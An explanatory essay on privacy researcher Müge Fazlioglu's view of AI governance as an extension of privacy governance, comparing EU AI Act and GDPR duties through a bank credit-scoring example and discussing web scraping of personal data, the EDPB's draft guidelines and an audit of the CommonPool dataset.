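# Müge Fazlioglu's view of AI governance as an extension of privacy governance

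## Fazlioglu's work and the data protection ideas she starts from

Müge Fazlioglu researches privacy law and policy at the IAPP, the professional association for people who manage privacy in companies and public bodies. The association began as the International Association of Privacy Professionals and now also trains and certifies people in AI governance, meaning the laws and internal rules that direct how organisations build, sell and use AI. Fazlioglu starts from data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect and use personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person) and gives people rights over that data. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

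Fazlioglu's and her colleagues' writing on AI supports a view of AI governance as an extension of privacy governance, meaning the policies, assessments, records and staff an organisation already uses to meet its privacy duties. The view is a reconstruction: Fazlioglu states one part outright, another is inferred from her comparisons of laws, and a third comes mostly from other people at or around the IAPP.

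### Career and publications

The IAPP's profile *Müge Fazlioglu* lists law degrees from Marmara University and Stockholm University and a doctorate in law and social science from Indiana University, Bloomington. Before she joined the IAPP, she held research fellowships at two Indiana centres, one for cybersecurity and one for law and ethics in health information. Her title at the IAPP is Principal Researcher, Privacy Law and Policy. She still held it in April 2026, when the IAPP published her *EU AI Act*, a chart comparing the GDPR with the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and models.

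Her dissertation examined the risk-based approach to privacy in the European Union and the United States. Under this approach, an organisation's duties grow with the harm its use of data could cause, so a bakery needs to take less care with its cake orders than a clinic does with its patient files. She looked in particular at how the sensitivity of information affects the assessment of risk. The GDPR, for instance, generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. *Beyond the “Nature” of Data* (Fazlioglu, 2019) examined the obstacles to protecting sensitive information in the same two legal systems. This background applies fairly directly to AI, because the AI Act also scales its duties to risk.

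Most of her work on AI dates from 2023 and after. That year she wrote *Training AI on personal data scraped from the web* and a review of US federal AI policy, both for the IAPP, and an article on the disputed points in the AI Act negotiations. A report on consumers followed in February 2024. Her profile also lists a compliance matrix for the AI Act and the US article in a series on AI law around the world, although Kibby, Sentinella and Hilton wrote the current text of that article (*Global AI Governance Law and Policy*). Nearly all of this work explains the law to practitioners. It contains little advocacy, which is one reason her general view has to be pieced together.

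### Six ideas from data protection law

A supermarket loyalty card illustrates the ideas Fazlioglu's argument relies on. The supermarket records what each cardholder buys. Those records are personal data, and the supermarket is their "controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use them.

Fairness means that the chain may not use the records deceptively, or in ways that hurt customers without good reason. If it worked out from a woman's shopping that she was pregnant and quietly withdrew her discounts, it would struggle to defend that as fair. In discussions of AI, "fairness" often means something else. The IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024), a chart by the association's research team, groups fairness with nondiscrimination and bias, which usually involve comparing how a system treats different groups of people. A privacy officer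 and an engineer can therefore agree that a system must be fair but have different tests in mind.

Transparency requires the chain to explain what it records and why, in language customers can follow. The card's application form is the obvious place to do this. Purpose limitation then bars the chain from using the records in ways incompatible with the purpose it stated there. If it collected them to run a discount scheme, it may not, for example, sell them to a life insurer that wants to price policies.

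Now suppose the chain plans to link its cards to cameras that recognise shoppers' faces. It must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires for any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Staff write down what the system would do, whether the chain needs it, what could go wrong for shoppers and how to reduce that risk. The timing matters most, because the chain can still drop or redesign a system it has not yet bought.

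The customer has individual rights. She can ask for a copy of her records, have the chain correct purchases it has wrongly attributed to her, and in some circumstances object to a use of her data or have the data erased. She also has a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made by software alone. Accountability requires the chain to be able to prove that it has done all this. When a data protection authority, the public regulator, asks for proof, the chain must produce its records and its assessment. Privacy offices spend much of their daily work preparing for that request.

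The IAPP team drew privacy and AI governance as two overlapping circles. Impact assessments, individual rights, risk management and enforcement sit in the overlap. Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect no more data than it needs, sits on the privacy side. The AI side includes intellectual property and compute governance, which is control over the computing power that AI requires. The drawing is consistent with AI governance having grown out of privacy governance, but equally consistent with both fields having taken the same tools from older risk management practice. The team made no claim about how either field originated, and Fazlioglu's name does not appear on the chart.

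### The argument in three steps

**AI systems use personal data, so privacy law already applies to them.** In her article on scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, Fazlioglu wrote that the GDPR's provisions "likely apply" to AI technologies that run on scraped personal data. In her review of US policy, she reported that American regulators regard existing law, including credit and consumer protection law, as binding on companies that use AI. She expected US regulation in the short term to consist more of working out how existing laws apply than of passing new ones.

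Others have since made the same point more forcefully. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, describe the lesson from privacy regulators as "there is no AI exceptionalism". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has drafted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on the basis that the GDPR covers such training. The premise does limit the conclusion, however. The GDPR regulates what happens to personal data, as the lawyer Tomaszewski points out in *One compliance program for two frameworks*. It would not apply to the maker of a model that predicts turbine wear from vibration readings, even though the model may be dangerous if it fails.

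**New AI laws reuse the tools of privacy law.** Fazlioglu provides evidence for this idea more than she argues for it. Her April 2026 comparison, part of the IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026) series, pairs AI Act duties with GDPR duties on impact assessments, notices and record-keeping. She calls the record-keeping rules "mirroring obligations". But she also says the two laws have "different regulatory logics", since the AI Act is a product safety regulation. The idea that AI law is built from privacy law is an inference from her chart, and her introduction to the chart gives some reason for caution about it.

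Her colleagues come closer to saying that AI governance and privacy governance are related. Hullen, in *Leveraging GDPR compliance*, counts more than 30 mentions of the GDPR in the AI Act and finds this unsurprising, because developers train many models on datasets that include personal data. Another chapter in the same series, the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, presents transparency and accountability as principles that both fields share. It also describes "undeniable friction" between the GDPR's principles and AI, most clearly over data minimisation.

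**People who run privacy programs are well placed to govern AI.** Fazlioglu's own work supports this step the least. The closest link is a web conference by Hullen, Roccia and colleagues (2024), *EU AI Act compliance*, at which she was one of four contributors. The organisers said it would cover areas where companies could draw on their privacy programs, including documentation, AI literacy and the rights of individuals. Their announcement doesn't record what she said at the event. They also wrote only of a "head-start", a much weaker claim than that privacy staff should be in charge. In her 2023 review of US policy, Fazlioglu touched on the division of labour and left the daily work to "professionals who create and use AI", a much wider group than privacy staff.

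Bolder versions of this view come from other writers. According to a 2025 Canadian column for the IAPP, J. Trevor Hughes of the IAPP wanted the privacy and AI fields to mingle, while Omer Tene once suggested they should mingle less. The column says that events had settled the matter in Hughes's favour by 2025. In the IAPP's *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*, an outside contributor makes the case for privacy staff, but reports that friends in the profession find their minds go blank at terms such as "model drift" and "red teaming". The IAPP has a stake in the answer because it has widened its mission to include AI governance, as Bracy recounts in *What makes an AI governance professional*.

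The third step also needs a premise that the other two do not supply. Two laws can both require an impact assessment, but the assessments can require different knowledge to write. Someone who can judge whether a bank should hold a customer's data may not be able to judge whether the bank's model is accurate. Whether privacy staff are well placed to govern AI therefore depends on skills and organisation, not only on similarities between the laws.

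### What consumers say about AI and privacy

Fazlioglu's consumer research also supports the argument. If people see AI partly as a threat to their privacy, an organisation that wants their trust has a reason to begin its AI governance with privacy, whatever the law requires.

Her main evidence is a survey that the IAPP published in March 2023. It covered 4,750 people in 19 countries (Fazlioglu, *Most consumers want data privacy and will act to defend it*). An even split would mean 250 people per country, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the survey is better suited to pooled results than to comparisons between countries. In *Privacy and Consumer Trust*, Fazlioglu (2023) reports that 27% of respondents were very concerned about online privacy in general and 41% were somewhat concerned, which makes the 68% that she often cites. On AI,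 57% agreed that its use in collecting and processing personal data poses a significant threat to privacy, 27% were neutral and 12% disagreed.

The survey question asked respondents to judge AI as a means of handling personal data, so it already tied AI to privacy. In her 2024 report, the shorter caption for the same result, "The use of AI poses a significant threat to privacy", reads as a judgment about AI in general, which the survey does not support.

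Fazlioglu's *Privacy and Consumer Trust Report* offers some evidence that people act on their privacy concerns. Over the previous 12 months, 85% of respondents said they had deleted a phone app because of privacy worries, and 67% said they had decided against an online purchase for the same reason. Fazlioglu uses these figures against the "privacy paradox", the idea that people claim to value privacy and then give it away. She argues that people can care about their privacy and still manage it badly when the notices they must read are long and hard to follow. The figures are self-reported, though, and concern apps and shops in general. A finding closer to AI is that most respondents preferred a combination of humans and computers to process their data.

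Fazlioglu based the IAPP's *Consumer Perspectives of Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on the 2023 survey and many studies by others, on subjects from voice assistants to dating apps, rather than on a new poll. She concluded that worries about privacy were affecting attitudes to AI. One of her sources, a Pew Research Center survey, found that 81% of respondents expected AI companies to use the information they collect in ways that would make people uncomfortable. Fazlioglu also estimated that between a quarter and a third of consumers were undecided about how AI would affect their privacy.

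According to the report, the Brookings Institution found in 2018 that 49% of consumers expected AI to reduce privacy, 12% expected no effect, 5% expected more privacy and 34% did not know. In *Overcoming the AI Privacy Predicament*, an Infosecurity Magazine article about the report, Fazlioglu mistakenly credits Brookings with finding that 57% expected a net negative effect and 34% were unsure. The 57% is from the IAPP's own survey, and she most likely carried it over into the sentence about Brookings. The error turns just under half into a clear majority and merges two questions asked about five years apart.

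Survey results like these also depend on the question asked. The IAPP report cites a Forbes Advisor survey in which 65% of respondents were likely to trust a business that uses AI, and a Pew survey in which 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Fazlioglu calls the findings on trust inconclusive. The data are old, too. Brookings polled people four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the IAPP published its survey about four months after the release.

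Even perfect surveys could not show how governments should regulate AI. Someone who agrees that AI threatens privacy has not said whether that threat matters more than losing a job or being harmed by a faulty system, or whether data protection law is a better remedy than product safety law. Some of the evidence in Fazlioglu's report suggests that privacy is not people's only concern. Most people in one Pew study opposed using AI to decide who qualifies for public assistance, perhaps more because a machine would have power over the decision than because it would use their data. About 38% of workers in another study worried that AI would make some or all of their duties obsolete. In health care, several studies found people willing to give up some privacy or transparency for convenience or better results. Fazlioglu's recommendations do not go beyond what surveys can support. She advises companies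 to explain clearly how they use data and to address privacy when they design a product, arguing that people will then be more willing to use it.

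## The EU AI Act set against the GDPR

Fazlioglu's April 2026 chart of nine pairings is the main evidence that AI law reuses the tools of privacy law. Three months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and she updated the chart in October. Her new introduction is slightly gloomier because, besides many points of overlap, she now finds "even tension and inconsistency" between the laws in some places.

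Both laws apply to a bank that buys an AI system from a software company to score loan applicants. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the Act permits it under strict duties, most of which start on 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies to the bank because loan applications contain personal data.

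### Two regulatory logics

When Fazlioglu updated the chart, she kept her contrast between the AI Act as a product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines human rights. She softens it a little by adding that the Act brings concern for individual rights into how organisations design their systems.

EU product safety law covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a product, the maker must show that it meets set requirements. The maker tests it, often against a technical standard, writes up the results and declares that the product conforms. For some riskier products, an independent testing company, known as a notified body, must check the maker's work. After the sale, market surveillance authorities can inspect the product and order the maker to fix or recall it, even if no consumer has asserted a right.

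The GDPR starts from a person and the information about her. It binds whoever uses that information, for as long as they use it, and gives her rights against them.

Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules will cover a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. A copy that a bank buys in 2028 would still count as an existing system if the software company sold the first copy before the rules applied and has not significantly changed the design since. The bank could use it for years without carrying out the Act's impact assessment. This exemption makes sense for manufacturers that cannot easily rebuild products they have sold. Data protection law has no equivalent, so the bank's customers have the same GDPR rights however old the software is.

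### Where the bank's GDPR work carries over

The table lists Fazlioglu's nine pairings, with the AI Act's article numbers as they have stood since July 2026. The last column applies the pairings to the bank.

| Subject | AI Act | GDPR | How far the bank's GDPR work covers the AI Act side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Article 27 | Article 35 | In part |
| Notices to people | Article 26(11) | Articles 13–15 and 22 | Mostly |
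| Records | Articles 11, 12 and 26(6) | Article 30 | In part |
| Security | Article 15(5) | Article 32 | In part |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Article 22 | Very little |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Article 4a, formerly 10(5) | Article 9 | The safeguards, but not the testing |
| Logs and individual rights | Articles 12 and 26(6) | Articles 15–22 | Handling requests, but not keeping the logs |
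| Testing sandboxes | Articles 57–59 | Article 9(2)(g) | The legal basis for using data |
| Enforcement | Chapter VII | Chapter VI | Very little, as the regulator differs |

**Impact assessments** are the closest match. The bank has probably already written a DPIA for its lending. The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Hullen notes that it covers only certain high-risk uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm could follow and who will oversee the system.

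Suppose the model treats an applicant's postcode as a sign that she will default. The bank may hold the postcode lawfully and store it securely, yet the model could still lead it to reject most applicants from a poor district. A FRIA should identify that risk, and so should a good DPIA, because the GDPR test covers people's rights and freedoms generally, not only their privacy. How much the FRIA adds therefore depends on how narrowly the bank's privacy office has been writing its DPIAs.

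Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), said at an IAPP conference that an organisation that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but that the reverse is not necessarily true (reported by Roccia in *A view from Brussels*). Where a DPIA already meets part of the FRIA duty, the omnibus now lets the bank refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA.

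The bank must send the result of its FRIA to the market surveillance authority, whereas a data protection authority normally sees a DPIA only if it asks for it or if the bank cannot reduce a high risk. The European Commission's AI Office has drafted a template for the FRIA, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that deployers must use it once it is final. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.

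**Notices** need less work. The bank already tells applicants what data it collects and why, and it can add that a high-risk AI system helps to assess them. The AI Act duty also applies when the system merely assists with a decision, while the GDPR's specific duty to give "meaningful information" concerns the automated decisions covered by its Article 22. Stephan Geering, a privacy and AI compliance officer at the education company Blackboard, told the conference that GDPR notices help people use their rights, while AI notices can help build trust in the technology.

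Fazlioglu wrote of "mirroring obligations" in record-keeping. Both laws require records that an authority can inspect, but the contents are quite different. The GDPR record is an inventory, which might have one line for lending that gives the purpose, the types of data and who receives them. The AI Act requires technical documentation of how the company built the system, and logs that the system generates automatically as it runs. A bank with a complete GDPR inventory may therefore have no record of what its model did on a particular day.

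Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that in November 2026 the European Parliament approved relief from the GDPR's inventory duty for firms with up to 1,000 employees, though the Council had yet to give its final approval. The relief excludes data uses likely to put people's rights at high risk, so even a small bank probably couldn't use it for loan scoring.

The two laws' **security** requirements also overlap only in part. The bank's GDPR measures protect applicants' data from theft, loss and misuse. The AI Act requires the software company to make the system accurate and robust as well as secure, including against attacks on the model itself, such as slipping false examples into the training data. Such an attack could make the model approve bad loans without any customer records being stolen. The omnibus now spares some providers from proving cybersecurity twice, but this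 relief covers overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, a product law, not with the GDPR.

### Human oversight

Fazlioglu pairs Article 14 of the AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, but the parallel is much weaker than it looks. Article 14 is a design requirement. The company that makes a bank's scoring system must build it so that a person can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to overrule or stop it. The bank must then assign that job to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 22 gives the applicant a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. If an exception lets the bank automate the decision, she can usually contest the outcome and have a person step in.

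If a bank's software refuses a loan applicant with no human involved, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, even if the software is a crude formula that hardly counts as AI. When a loan officer reads every file, considers the score and makes a real decision, Article 22 does not apply, because the software did not decide alone. Article 14 of the AI Act still applies, and for good reason, since the officer may have fallen into the habit of agreeing with the software. This tendency is called automation bias, and Fazlioglu noted in 2023 that the Act would require operators to know about it.

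The bank's existing work under Article 22 therefore gives it something like an appeals process. This helps applicants who complain, but it does nothing for the thousands who never do, and it doesn't make an opaque system easier to supervise.

The two provisions may soon differ more. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. According to Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia's conference slides, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, it would let an organisation justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate more of its lending, but the AI Act's design requirement would stay the same. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early December 2026.

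### Where the laws pull against each other

The sharpest conflict is over data such as ethnic origin or health. To check whether its model refuses too many applicants from an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally bans the use of these special categories of data, so a cautious privacy officer would not want the bank to collect them. Without them, the bank could not detect the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

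When Fazlioglu published her chart, Article 10(5) of the AI Act contained a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank, as a deployer, could not rely on it. The omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI. The new article permits this use of sensitive data but does not require the bank to test for bias. It already applies, well before most of the high-risk duties do. Fazlioglu's October update reflects the change by dropping "in high-risk AI systems" from the end of this pairing's heading.

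People who work on privacy will recognise the conditions in Article 4a. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must restrict access, limit reuse and delete the data once it has corrected the bias, if not before. It must also include its reasons in the records it keeps under the GDPR. Article 4a is probably the best single piece of evidence for the extension view, since legislators solved a problem specific to AI almost entirely with data protection tools.

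The two laws still fit together awkwardly. The bank may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, which seems to prevent it from giving the data to the software company, the only party able to repair the model. Geering thought "the balance isn't quite right yet".

Logs cause a smaller conflict. The AI Act requires the bank to keep them so that people can trace what the system did, and Fazlioglu warns that personal data in the logs may complicate people's rights to access, correct or erase it. Erasure is the easier case, because the GDPR already lifts that right where EU law obliges an organisation to keep the data. Access is harder in practice, because an applicant who asks for all her data may be entitled to entries scattered through logs designed for tracing faults, which the bank will have to find and make readable.

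The last conflict arises in sandboxes, where a regulator supervises the testing of a new AI system before its launch. The bank might, for example, want to test a new model on ten years of old loan files. Fazlioglu points out that sandbox participants still need a legal basis under the GDPR. She suggests that they may be able to rely on "substantial public interest" to reuse data collected for another purpose, but expects that member states may disagree about when this is allowed. Making loan decisions cheaper seems unlikely to qualify. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, and must involve its data protection authority where the tests use personal data.

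### Duties with no partner in the GDPR

The nine pairings show that a privacy office has work to do on the AI Act, but because the chart lists only connections between the Act and the GDPR, it doesn't show how much of the Act falls outside those pairings. Fazlioglu has also mapped the Digital Markets Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive against the GDPR in the same IAPP series, and few people would call the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large platforms, an extension of privacy governance.

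As the provider, the software company must run a risk management system and a quality management system, assess the product's conformity before selling it, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. Hullen compares these reports to the GDPR's 72-hour notice of a data breach, and the office procedures may well be similar, but a serious incident can happen without any breach of personal data. If the bank built its own scoring system, it would become the provider and take on all of these duties, few of which its privacy office would have handled before.

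Working out whether the strict duties apply can itself be new work. In her 2023 IAPP article on the negotiations over the Act, Fazlioglu cited a study of more than 100 AI systems, which found that 18% were high-risk and about 40% could not be clearly classified. The bank's case is easier to classify because the Act lists creditworthiness by name.

But the product safety side of the Act is at its mildest for loan scoring. The Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and credit. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. The maker of a credit scoring system checks the system itself and keeps the paperwork ready for the authorities, which is close to what the GDPR means by accountability.

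By contrast, an Annex I system such as the safety component of a surgical device may use no personal data, and its maker will get more help from engineers who know medical device law than from a privacy officer. This was also the part of the Act that legislators fought over in 2026. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that twelve hours of talks on the omnibus collapsed in April over how the Act should overlap with product laws. The final text moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law.

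"Extension of privacy governance" therefore fairly describes much of what the bank must do as a deployer that handles personal data, but it does not fit the Act as a whole well, as Fazlioglu's own phrase about regulatory logics suggests.

### Who enforces the Act

In 2023 Fazlioglu thought the Act's enforcement structure resembled the GDPR's. National authorities would sit on an AI Board "similar in function" to the EDPB. The Board now exists, but it has less power than the EDPB. It mainly advises and makes recommendations, while the EDPB can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions.

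She also wrote that the most interesting developments might lie outside the text of the Act, in the growing role of data protection authorities. This forecast has held up well for the GDPR, which those authorities have used against AI companies. They have a smaller role under the AI Act. They, or bodies with similar independence, supervise certain systems in policing, border control and the courts, and member states can give them further responsibilities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, now describes itself as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority".

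The bank will normally answer to its national financial supervisor for its use of the scoring system. The omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems built by the developer of the general-purpose model they run on. If the software company had built the scoring system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank. The data protection authority could still investigate either one under the GDPR. If it wanted documents produced under the AI Act, it could ask the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

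This arrangement matters for the claim that privacy staff are well placed to govern AI, because a bank's risk and compliance staff usually deal with the financial supervisor and have been answering its questions about credit models since long before the AI Act.

### The timetable and the missing guidelines

In 2023, Fazlioglu expected the Act to take effect in late 2025 or early 2026. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

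The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, but the expected date has kept slipping. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) said they should be ready early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In January the EDPB and EDPS promised them for "later this year". In March an EU official said that the guidelines would not wait for the omnibus and that a draft would appear within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). By June, Roccia was expecting a draft soon and thought a final version might follow by the end of the year.

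As of early December 2026, even the draft of the AI Act guidelines had apparently not appeared. Fazlioglu's October update doesn't mention it, and neither does Pliauškaitė's review of November's events, published on 3 December. The EDPB had, however, finished its guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act in September. Pažereckaitė had indicated that the AI Act guidelines could allow one document to serve as both a FRIA and a DPIA. Until the guidelines are published, the omnibus allows the bank to copy from one assessment into the other, and there is a draft template it can copy into.

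## Existing law applied to training data and automated decisions

Fazlioglu forecast in 2023 that American AI regulation would at first rely mainly on existing laws, only some of them privacy laws. Her review of US federal policy for the IAPP (2023) cites Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. It also cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Of these, only the Fair Credit Reporting Act looks much like data protection law, since it governs the files that companies keep on people.

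Her most detailed example concerns lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that this duty holds even if the lender uses a "black-box" model that is hard to interpret. A lender must not use a model for the decision if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. If it later approximates how the model reached the decision, it must be able to show that the approximation is accurate. A privacy lawyer would recognise this duty as a right to an explanation, although it comes from an anti-discrimination law.

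The forecast has held up well at the federal level. Kibby and colleagues write that the United States still has no general AI statute and that federal agencies have mostly issued guidance on the laws they already enforce. Several states, however, have passed AI laws since 2023, and Colorado has already replaced its first one.

### Scraping a public page

Suppose a graphic designer posts her résumé on a public portfolio site, and an AI company's software copies it to train a model. Fazlioglu's 2023 IAPP article on scraping shows that whether she has any say depends on which law applies.

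Most American disputes over scraping have centered on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who had searched a government database for private reasons had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. The court asked whether a gate was up or down, meaning that the act punishes people who get past a closed gate.

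The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded in April 2022 that a public web page has no gate. The case was a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a data analytics firm that had scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The ruling did little to help hiQ, which had lost its investors and clients years earlier and settled in December 2022 after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Fazlioglu notes that the settlement left no binding precedent on scraping. The people whose profiles hiQ had copied were not parties to the case, and the designer would be in much the same position if her portfolio site sued the AI company.

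State privacy laws protect individuals, but most exclude publicly available information. California's exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person has made public, unless she restricted it to a specific audience. The designer's résumé probably falls outside the law. Even where the exclusion does not apply, California's regulations don't require a business to notify people at collection if it gets their data from elsewhere and neither sells nor shares it. Fazlioglu considered it an open question how far these laws protect people whose data trains AI. Connecticut has since narrowed its exclusion for public information, according to *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary of new state laws by the law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein.

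The GDPR has no such exclusion. A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, wherever it got the data, and in 2023 Fazlioglu doubted that scrapers could find one. Consent was hard to obtain, and she thought the other bases held "little promise". Her main example was Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from billions of scraped photographs. In 2022, the Italian data protection authority fined the company €20 million and rejected its claim to a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation use data without consent if the effect on people does not outweigh its reasons.

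Enforcement has been slower and less certain than the GDPR's wording might suggest. The UK regulator also fined Clearview in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the GDPR did not cover Clearview's work for foreign law enforcement. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the courts had mainly decided the question of jurisdiction. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the fine is weak evidence of what the law requires.

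### Europe's draft rules for scrapers

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 are more generous to AI companies than a reader of Fazlioglu's article would expect. The Board agrees with her that consent will rarely work, because a scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it collects. But it accepts that legitimate interest can work if the company has a lawful and clearly stated interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and passes a test that balances that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned.

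In one of the Board's examples, a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards against misuse, and cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company building a text model generally can if it takes only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public, respects copyright, limits what the model memorises, lists its sources and helps people use their rights.

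The balance depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. It would favour the AI company if the designer's portfolio site told users that others might scrape their pages, and the designer if the site banned scraping and used technical measures to block it. The Board adds that a site's failure to block scrapers doesn't amount to consent from its users.

The Board also lets a company that scrapes twenty years of posts by millions of unnamed people publish a general notice instead of contacting each of them, but a company that scrapes the names and email addresses of a forum's 5,000 members must write to them. For sensitive data such as health information, the Board draws on a 2019 judgment about search engines. A scraper that collects such data only by accident may not be subject to the GDPR's full ban, but it must filter the data out beforehand, delete any it still collects and stop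 the model from revealing whatever remains.

### What one scraped dataset contained

There is good evidence that personal data does slip through. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public research dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images assembled from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million items, and used software to read text in the images and flag likely personal information. They then checked the flagged items by hand, because the software tended to mistake random digits for identity numbers.

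They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also searched for résumés and managed to download 3,634 possible matches, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They traced 168 of these to real people with a public presence online, requiring at least three matching details for each, such as a job title or a graduation year. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, since the keyword search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

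As a precaution, the curators ran a tool that blurs faces by default. It detected about 91% of faces in their own tests, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images.

The audit covers only CommonPool, a dataset used for models that work with images. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders don't know which commercial models used CommonPool, although it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion. A model trained on a résumé will not necessarily reproduce it. But the audit supports Fazlioglu's premise that AI trained on scraped pages involves personal data. It also complicates the EDPB's test of reasonable expectations, because most of the résumés the auditors could date were online before 2022, when few job seekers would have thought about generative AI.

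### The limits of individual choice

In theory, the designer could protect her own interests, but she would have to learn that the dataset exists, find her résumé among 12.8 billion items and ask the curators to remove it. CommonPool is a list of links and captions, so taking the résumé off her portfolio site would keep the image out of later downloads, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. Other websites might also have copied it. Hong and colleagues traced one image of a social security number to an account in the person's own name, then found the same image on a second site. If a company has already trained a model on her résumé, the EDPB concedes that the company cannot easily delete it from the model.

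The law professor Daniel Solove calls this reliance on individual choice "privacy self-management" and argues that people face too many notices and hidden inferences for it to work. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), he and Woodrow Hartzog go further and argue that scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation.

They would require scrapers to have a legitimate basis, encourage scraping in the public interest and restrict harmful uses. They do not want a ban, because search engines, journalists and researchers also scrape. They would also treat a website's failure to guard against scrapers as a lapse in data security. In August 2023, twelve privacy authorities similarly urged social media companies to detect bots and limit how often an account can visit. Fazlioglu's article quotes her colleague Cobun Zweifel-Keegan,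 who says one reason to put pressure on the websites is that exceptions for public data make it hard to pursue whoever uses the data later.

This is a serious objection to notice and consent, but a weaker one to privacy law as a whole, which also places duties on companies. In its draft, the EDPB tells scrapers to consider synthetic data first, define what they will collect, skip sites used mainly by children, filter out phone numbers and monitor the finished model's output. These steps would protect the designer even if she never heard of the company. Fazlioglu was moving toward this approach in 2023, when she called consent, transparency and the right to object difficult to put into practice with scraping and recommended a risk-based approach backed by internal and external accountability.

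CommonPool, however, is a reason not to rely too heavily on company duties. Its curators filtered the data and blurred faces, but the auditors estimated that more than 100,000 résumés and at least 100 million images with unblurred faces remained. A duty to take precautions will do little unless somebody checks the results, as the Board's draft would require scrapers to do regularly.

### California and Colorado on automated decisions

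Individual rights are more likely to be effective when an organisation makes a decision about someone, because that person usually knows who is deciding and learns the result. For example, the designer might apply for a job with an employer that uses software to score applicants.

California regulates automated decision software through its existing privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, adopted the rules in July 2025. According to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions in finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Employers must also assess the risks and send the agency a summary by April 2028.

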